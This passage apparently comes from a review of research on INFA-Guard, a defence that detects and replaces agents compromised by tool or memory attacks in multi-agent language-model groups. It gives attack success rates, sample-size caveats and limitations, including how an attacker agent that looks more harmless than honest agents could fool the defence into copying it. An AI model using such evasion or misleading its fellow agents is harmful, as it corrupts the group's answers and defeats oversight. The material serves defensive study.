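| CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| GSM8K | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacks through tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Attacks on memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

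INFA-Guard matches or beats G-Safeguard in every row. Its rates are furthest below G-Safeguard's with GPT-4o-mini, by 84% for attacks through tools and 66% for attacks on memory, but are no lower on mathematics. Another defence, AgentSafe, did better than INFA-Guard against tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, with a rate of 0.3%.

Most of the published success rates for whole groups are exact multiples of 1/60, which suggests that each test used only about 60 questions. On CommonsenseQA with GPT-4o-mini, the majority answer was correct 76.7% of the time with INFA-Guard and 68.3% with G-Safeguard, a difference of five questions in 60.

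Part of the improvement may also come from GPT-4o itself. It is instructed to remove misleading content from an infected agent's reply and to give the correct answer. Because it is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, it may sometimes solve the question instead of just undoing the attack. OpenAI has since released several models stronger than both, including GPT-5 mini, which Abedini and colleagues tested. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues also count wrong answers that an agent would have given without an attack.

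The defence also worked in larger groups without new training. After three rounds, it reduced the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. It added about 7% to the text the language models read and 9% to the text they wrote. Zhou and colleagues also tested chains, trees and stars, where INFA-Guard again did better than the other defences on average. Their published averages combine the three layouts, so they don't show which layout is safest.

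INFA-Guard needs labelled examples of attacks for training and at least one round of messages before it can act. Its rule about neighbours can also fail, because a language model sometimes abandons a correct answer without anyone misleading it, and the defence might then wrongly identify an honest neighbour as the cause. A more serious failure would occur if an attacker learned to look more harmless than every honest agent. INFA-Guard would then use that attacker as the template for its replacements, adding more copies of it to the group.

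### Questions and observations

These results come mostly from question answering. ToolBench is the closest to classification, because the agents assign each request to one of five tools. Even there, all the agents read the same text, so an honest agent can check an attacker's argument against the question. Agents that run the same language model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sensors.

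Agents in a detection network couldn't check each other's reports by rereading the question, because the evidence would be in each agent's own recording. An honest agent that was the only one near an intruder would have to keep reporting it even though all the others disagreed, just as the stubborn attacker keeps to its answer.
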